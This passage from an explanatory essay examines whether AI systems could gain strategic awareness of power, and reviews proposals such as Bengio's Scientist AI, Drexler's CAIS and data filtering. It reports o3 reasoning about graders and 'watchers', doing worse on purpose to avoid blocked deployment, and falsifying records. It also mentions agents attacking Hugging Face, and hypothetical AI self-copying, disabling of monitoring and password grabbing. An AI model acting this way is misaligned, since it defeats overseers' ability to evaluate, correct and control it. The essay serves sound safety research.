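Carlsmith's remaining reason is that awareness and planning might emerge even if designers never sought them. Training a network hard enough on a harmless task, such as predicting text, could produce internal planning because planning helps with the task. Garfinkel, in his answers to Open Philanthropy, doubted that planning is a natural byproduct of sophistication. He said the most relevant evidence would be models that perform dramatically better when they have more time to think. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, are now evidence of that kind, although developers deliberately train them to reason this way.

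Tests of awareness itself have mostly measured situational awareness. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published eleven such tests and five tests of stealth, and found no concerning level of either ability in the models of mid-2025. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the next major model solved three of the eleven situational-awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google reported further gains in this area for Gemini 3.1 Pro but considered it too inconsistent to qualify as dangerous. In April 2026 Google added several levels to its *Frontier Safety Framework* for risks that may appear before a model reaches the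 company's critical thresholds, including one for stealth and situational awareness.

Low scores on such tests may soon rise. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by six outside reviewers, points out that situational awareness makes an AI product more useful. Google's developers will therefore be working to increase it, even though the safety argument depends on the AI lacking it. The reviewers wanted the company to specify what behaviour would invalidate the argument.

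More direct evidence of a byproduct comes from OpenAI. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied part of the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before it had any safety training. This part used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns reward, to improve the model's abilities. The researchers looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model when the task does not mention this. It became more common during the training, in tests of both ability and alignment. In the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model said its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training had included no such tests. In at least one test, metagaming increased while the reasoning stayed about the same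 length, so the increase there was not just a result of the model writing more.

In one experiment, a model's behaviour came close to strategic awareness. The researchers told the model that a high score on a set of questions would block its deployment, or, in a second version, that a low score would. As training went on, the model reasoned more and more about being evaluated, but only in the first version, where it had a reason to do badly on purpose. The finished o3, which had also had safety training, took misaligned actions in 10.8 per cent of samples in the first version, up from 1.7 per cent at the end of its ability training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the model was motivated at least partly by the consequences for its deployment or abilities. If they are right, it sometimes planned with an accurate idea of what humans could take away from it. However, the researchers had told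 it about the threat, and giving wrong answers on purpose takes very little understanding of power.

Other results were more reassuring, or at least less clear. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, safety training cut metagaming from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned better motives or had stopped writing the reasoning down. They confirmed metagaming in about 0.03 per cent of a sample of ChatGPT's replies from real use.

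### Does a language model have aims of its own?

All of these findings come from what models write, and a well-known argument holds that a language model's words are not evidence of its aims. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus described a model such as GPT-3 as a simulator. It is trained to predict text, so to predict what an ambitious politician would say next, it must simulate one convincingly. The ambition belongs to the character rather than the model, which will simulate a monk just as readily and has no preference between them. Murray Shanahan, a cognitive scientist, has similarly described chatbots as engaged in role play, using the game of twenty questions as an example. A chatbot that says it has thought of an object may not have settled on one, and if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits the earlier replies.

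On this view, a language model could know everything in its training text about gaining power without being a strategically aware planner, because it does not use that knowledge to pursue any goal. This is only partly reassuring. Gwern thought the danger of planning inside a tool was mostly theoretical until GPT-3 proved so good at imitating agents. Shanahan himself warns that a chatbot playing a character who wants to survive could do real harm if it can send email or spend money. If a character the model plays persists through a long task and uses the model's knowledge to make plans, it would meet Carlsmith's standard, because we would have to treat it as a planner to predict its behaviour.

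Reinforcement learning gives a model something to aim at besides plausible text. In Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, a model showed the same interest in scores and hidden checks whether it was keeping records, writing code or filling in a survey. If the simulator view were the whole story, the model's concerns should have changed with its role. Instead, it stepped outside the role to ask how someone would grade its performance. It also began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever might be checking its work, and did so more often as training went on. It probably didn't pick up that vocabulary from human writing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were similarly preoccupied with how OpenAI would score them.

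A defender of the simulator view can answer that reinforcement learning has only made one character dominant, an AI that tries hard to pass tests, and that the internet contains plenty of material for such a character. The researchers looked for a villainous persona like those produced in earlier experiments and found none. They also found that the model used ideas such as training and evaluation almost interchangeably, and in one transcript it wrote that only the grade for the current conversation mattered. Reinforcement learning seems to have weakened the claim that language models have no consistent aims. But the aim it has most visibly added, a good score on the current task, is far too short-lived to give a model much reason to want lasting power.

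## Proposals for useful AI without strategic awareness

If reinforcement learning gives models goals and general training gives them knowledge of power, a developer who wants useful AI without strategic awareness can leave out the goals, confine each system to a bounded task, keep people in charge of its actions, or withhold the knowledge. Only withholding the knowledge keeps a system from understanding power. The other approaches let it know a great deal about power but are meant to stop it from ever using that knowledge to plan.

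### Tools that show options

Karnofsky's map example comes from his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, the research group Yudkowsky co-founded. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage, in which he wrote that Google Maps is far more intelligent than he is at planning routes but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. He thought general AI could work the same way, and *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* quotes his claim that this "ought to be our default picture" of it.

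Yudkowsky replied that tool AI would not be trivial to build, and that it was not obvious that developers should or would build general AI that way. He also distrusted the comparison with Google Maps, which is far simpler than a human brain. The program that won Netflix's million-dollar prize blended 107 algorithms, and he thought people would find it much harder to work out why it made a particular prediction than with Google Maps.

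Karnofsky's default picture has done poorly as a forecast, since the leading companies now build agents. As a design, it depends on how well people can judge the options. A driver can usually see that a route is absurd, but an engineer who asks for a plan to keep a hospital's electricity on in any emergency may receive hundreds of steps and overlook the one that gives the software sole control of the switches.

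In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave a related warning that a powerful search may satisfy its stated criterion in a way its users never intended. In one of his examples, an evolutionary search had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the usual parts. It produced a circuit that worked as a radio, picking up signals from nearby computers and amplifying them. The search had no understanding of radios or of gaining power, so a tool can produce a plan that exploits something its users overlooked without having strategic awareness. Bostrom also worried that a sufficiently capable search might start to plan how to carry out the search itself, and that such a plan could begin with getting more computers. People would have a chance to refuse a plan that the tool returned, but they may not have a chance to refuse one that it made for carrying out the search.

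### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio's Scientist AI is a more detailed attempt to remove goals. He is developing it at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in June 2025. LawZero says agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (means of acting on the world). The Scientist AI would be as intelligent as possible, with little goal-directedness and few affordances.

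The design responds to an old problem with oracles. As Gwern points out, a system can make questions easier to answer by simplifying or controlling the world they are about. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that an AI rewarded for accurate forecasts would have a reason to do this, because a world without people would be easier to predict. He proposes training the system only on how well it explains existing data.

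*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this would work. Developers first rewrite the training data so that most text becomes a record of who claimed what, and only things such as measurements, proofs and program outputs enter as facts. If thousands of people write that the Earth is flat, the data record only that they wrote it. During training, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that might explain why they wrote it, always including the claim itself, and the predictor gives each statement a probability. The predictor may learn that a shared false belief explains the texts better than a flat Earth does. After training, users can ask whether a claim is true rather than what a person would say about it.

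Training aims for the Bayesian posterior, the probability each statement would have if the system's starting assumptions were correctly updated on all the data. Training must also satisfy "consequence invariance", which means that it never favours a predictor because of the effects of its answers. Developers therefore may not choose between two versions by checking which one's forecasts came true after release. They can add later events to the data for a new round of training, but only as observations to explain.

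Even a predictor that fully met this condition could still steer in some ways, as a worked example shows. A marker moves one step left or right along a number line each turn, and the predictor's published forecast affects the odds of each direction. To steer the marker to +5 from anywhere, the predictor would have to push it right at both −3 and +3. It can't, because the two halves of the line are interchangeable under its starting assumptions, so a push to the right at +3 requires an equal push to the left at −3. But it can push the marker towards zero from both sides without violating the condition. Bengio and colleagues require the symmetry only of the training process, because an imperfect predictor will usually violate it.

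Before releasing an answer, separate code uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a threshold, the code withholds the answer.

This guardrail needs a good understanding of power. Bengio and colleagues' examples of harm include a system that copies itself to an outside server and one that persuades its operators to disable monitoring. A predictor that could not foresee the results of such actions could not warn against them. Bengio and colleagues also expect the guardrail to model other agents' plans and deceptions and to forecast the effects of its own answers. It could probably answer both of Carlsmith's test questions, and it would lack strategic awareness only because it does not use the answers to pursue anything. Garfinkel's definition of an APS system would have included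 this kind of oracle, but Carlsmith's does not.

### What the theorem proves

The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount even behind the guardrail. It sorts possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers depart from the ideal posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when training begins from random settings, and let C be the most by which training can multiply the share in a band. Then, at every stage of training,

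P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most 0.1 per cent.

The proof is only a few lines long, and the result depends almost entirely on whether R and C are small. To suggest why R might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that seriously harms 100 healthy users despite having a guardrail. The harm takes 100 critical exchanges with each user, so the guardrail must make 10,000 mistakes in the same direction. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

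Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But the number is so small because it treats the mistakes as independent, and a predictor with a hidden goal could make all 10,000 mistakes for a single reason. They answer that the pattern is rare whatever causes it, and that consequence-invariant training gives no direct signal that would favour it. This is a reasonable argument for expecting C to be small, but it doesn't establish a value. They acknowledge that they cannot directly compute R or C and have not shown R to be small in any specific scenario. The argument has the same weakness as Turner's count of reward functions.

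The theorem is also limited to harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones. It leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, groups of interacting predictors and agents built on top of a predictor. The paper sets requirements for rewriting the data but gives no finished method for doing it. The claims about accuracy hold only as data and computing power grow without limit. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that accuracy and safety do not conflict, but this claim is about the design in theory and does not show that a predictor people can afford to train would compete with ordinary models.

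LawZero has funding but has not yet demonstrated a working product. In July 2026 it announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker Nvidia (LawZero, 2026), and in September it announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

Bengio expects the Scientist AI to be at least as capable as ordinary models, because its training forces it to reason in explicit steps. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described two ways to test this. One is to train models with fewer than 10 billion adjustable weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other is to adapt a larger existing model, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. The team had already found that most openly available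 models scored worse on standard tests after a little further training on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. This makes it hard to tell whether adapting a model with LawZero's method reduces its real ability.

### Wrapping the predictor in an agent

An honest predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A short program can list possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve a goal, and carry out the most promising one. Suppose the goal is to keep a company's website running for a year. The predictor may correctly estimate that success is more likely if the program first obtains the administrators' passwords. The predictor still has no goals, but the combined system has strategic awareness by Carlsmith's definition, because it chooses its actions using an accurate model of how access and control would help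 it achieve its goal.

Bengio does not dispute this and intends to build agents in much this way. He argues that the same predictor can also serve as a guardrail, estimating the chance of harm and blocking dangerous actions. He accepts that a clever agent trained separately might learn to find cases that the guardrail misjudges. He would therefore train the agent and guardrail as one network and have it reject actions when its estimate of harm is unreliable. He is optimistic about extending the guarantees to such agents, but the July paper does not do so.

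The predictor on its own would be useful for forecasting and research, and as a guardrail for other companies' agents. But customers who want an agent would get one that understands power and uses that understanding to plan, so its safety would depend on the guardrail. Bengio acknowledges that someone could remove the guardrail.

### Bounded services

A different approach gives systems goals but keeps those goals narrow. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes a model called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which general intelligence belongs to a growing collection of services that each perform a bounded task. Drexler does not restrict what the services know. A translation service may need broad knowledge of the world, and he argues that such knowledge is compatible with a safe focus on translation.

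The collection can cover every task because some of its services develop new services. A company that needs software to design bridges would ask a development service to build and test it. Separate services can also share the work of improving AI, so AI technology can advance quickly without any single system rewriting itself. Customers can still order agents, but agents are one product among many, and progress does not depend on them.

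Drexler also argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, which is a useful correction to Gwern's argument about slow human overseers. If a factory takes a year to build, a two-week board review adds only about 4 per cent to the time. Decisions about power often take a similarly long time to carry out, but they may not in a war or a cyberattack. A person who wants an AI to make money without supervision also has little use for a list of options.

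By 2023 Drexler had updated his view because of language models. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than an organised group of task-focused systems. But he wrote that dangerous agents could emerge with relative ease, perhaps unavoidably, and that language models seemed to make general agents easier to build than he had thought. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one general model could provide many. A developer who starts with such a model has to add the boundaries afterwards.

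Even well-bounded services can combine into a system that is not well bounded, as the four programs in Carlsmith's automated chief executive do. Suppose a regulator is considering whether to break up the company. One program generates thousands of proposals, including a plan to hire away the regulator's best staff and buy the newspapers that support the break-up. The earnings program rates this plan highly because it has learned how regulators and newspapers affect profits. The checking program finds nothing unlawful, and the program that divides up the work splits the plan into routine recruitment and purchasing tasks.

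None of the four programs is an APS system. The earnings program models what the company would gain from the plan but doesn't choose anything, and the proposing program only searches for plans that score well. Yet the company adopts the plan because of the power it would bring, so the whole system plans with strategic awareness. An inspector who examined each program separately would miss this. Drexler himself lists the conditions for avoiding such emergent agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study.

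The checking program gives weaker protection than its error rate suggests. Suppose the system considers 10,000 plans, and the 100 with the highest predicted earnings all involve an illegal bid for control. If the checker catches each one independently with probability 0.99, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The company would then choose such a plan, because its predicted earnings are higher than those of any lawful one. Bengio raises the same concern about agents that exploit a guardrail's mistakes. A human board at the final step helps if it can recognise what the plan is for.

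### Limits on autonomy

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who leads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, proposes legal restrictions on AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so that people stay in charge. Systems without high levels of all three would still be allowed. For example, a program that predicts protein shapes would be acceptable because it is narrow and takes no actions. He would enforce the restrictions partly by limiting computing power and partly by placing the heaviest legal liability on developers of systems that combine all three.

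Strategic awareness is not on Aguirre's list, and his restriction would not cover exactly the systems that have it. A general system that only answers questions could know as much about power as Bengio's predictor. A narrow but autonomous system for military planning could also be strategically aware. But the law would cover the agents that most worry Carlsmith. It would also ease a problem that voluntary designs do not address, which is that a company that keeps people in the loop falls behind rivals that do not, unless the law binds those rivals too.

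Enforcement would be difficult because autonomy is easy to add. The short program that turns a predictor into an agent could run on a customer's computer, so an inspector who examined only the predictor would not find it. The rules would also have to apply before a product goes on sale, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them.

### Withheld knowledge

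Developers could instead try to keep knowledge of power, or of AI itself, out of the training data. Experiments with other dangerous subjects suggest that filtering need not make a model less useful elsewhere. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material about biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did no worse on unrelated tasks, and they resisted substantial later training on the missing subject. But they could still use the information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so filtering would be less effective for an agent that can search the web.

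Power is also a much broader subject than biological weapons, and it appears in history, fiction, law and office email. Filtering it strictly out of the training data might do little harm to a system that designs new materials, but it would ruin one that negotiates contracts. Training only on old books would remove facts about data centres and AI companies but leave plenty about ambition and deceit. A model trained on Machiavelli that learned from its instructions that it ran on a computer someone could switch off would have much of what it needed to work out the rest of its strategic situation.

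Filtering text may not control everything a model can learn about its situation, because it may be able to learn some facts without text. In experiments that LawZero published in 2026, Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read a particular sentence. The models could easily identify which sentence it was, often with perfect accuracy. With examples in the prompt, they could also learn to tell random noise from dropout, a technique that switches off parts of a network and that developers have used during training. The researchers suggest that a model might use such a signal to detect that it is in training, whatever its data contained. This is still far from strategic awareness, because the models were answering multiple-choice questions about the disturbance and did not have to work out what it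 meant for them.

The table sets out what each proposal removes and what it leaves in place.

| Proposal | Property removed | What the system may still know about power | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tools | Goals | Anything relevant to the options it shows | People may carry out plans they do not understand |
| Scientist AI | Goals | As much as the data support, including the effects of its own answers | A short program can turn it into an agent |
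| CAIS | Broad scope of each task | Anything useful for its task | Bounded services can together plan with strategic awareness |
| Aguirre's legal limits | Autonomy, when combined with generality and intelligence | Anything, if people control its actions | Autonomy is cheap to add and hard to police |
| Filtered training data | The knowledge itself | Whatever it can infer or read later | Many useful jobs require the missing knowledge |
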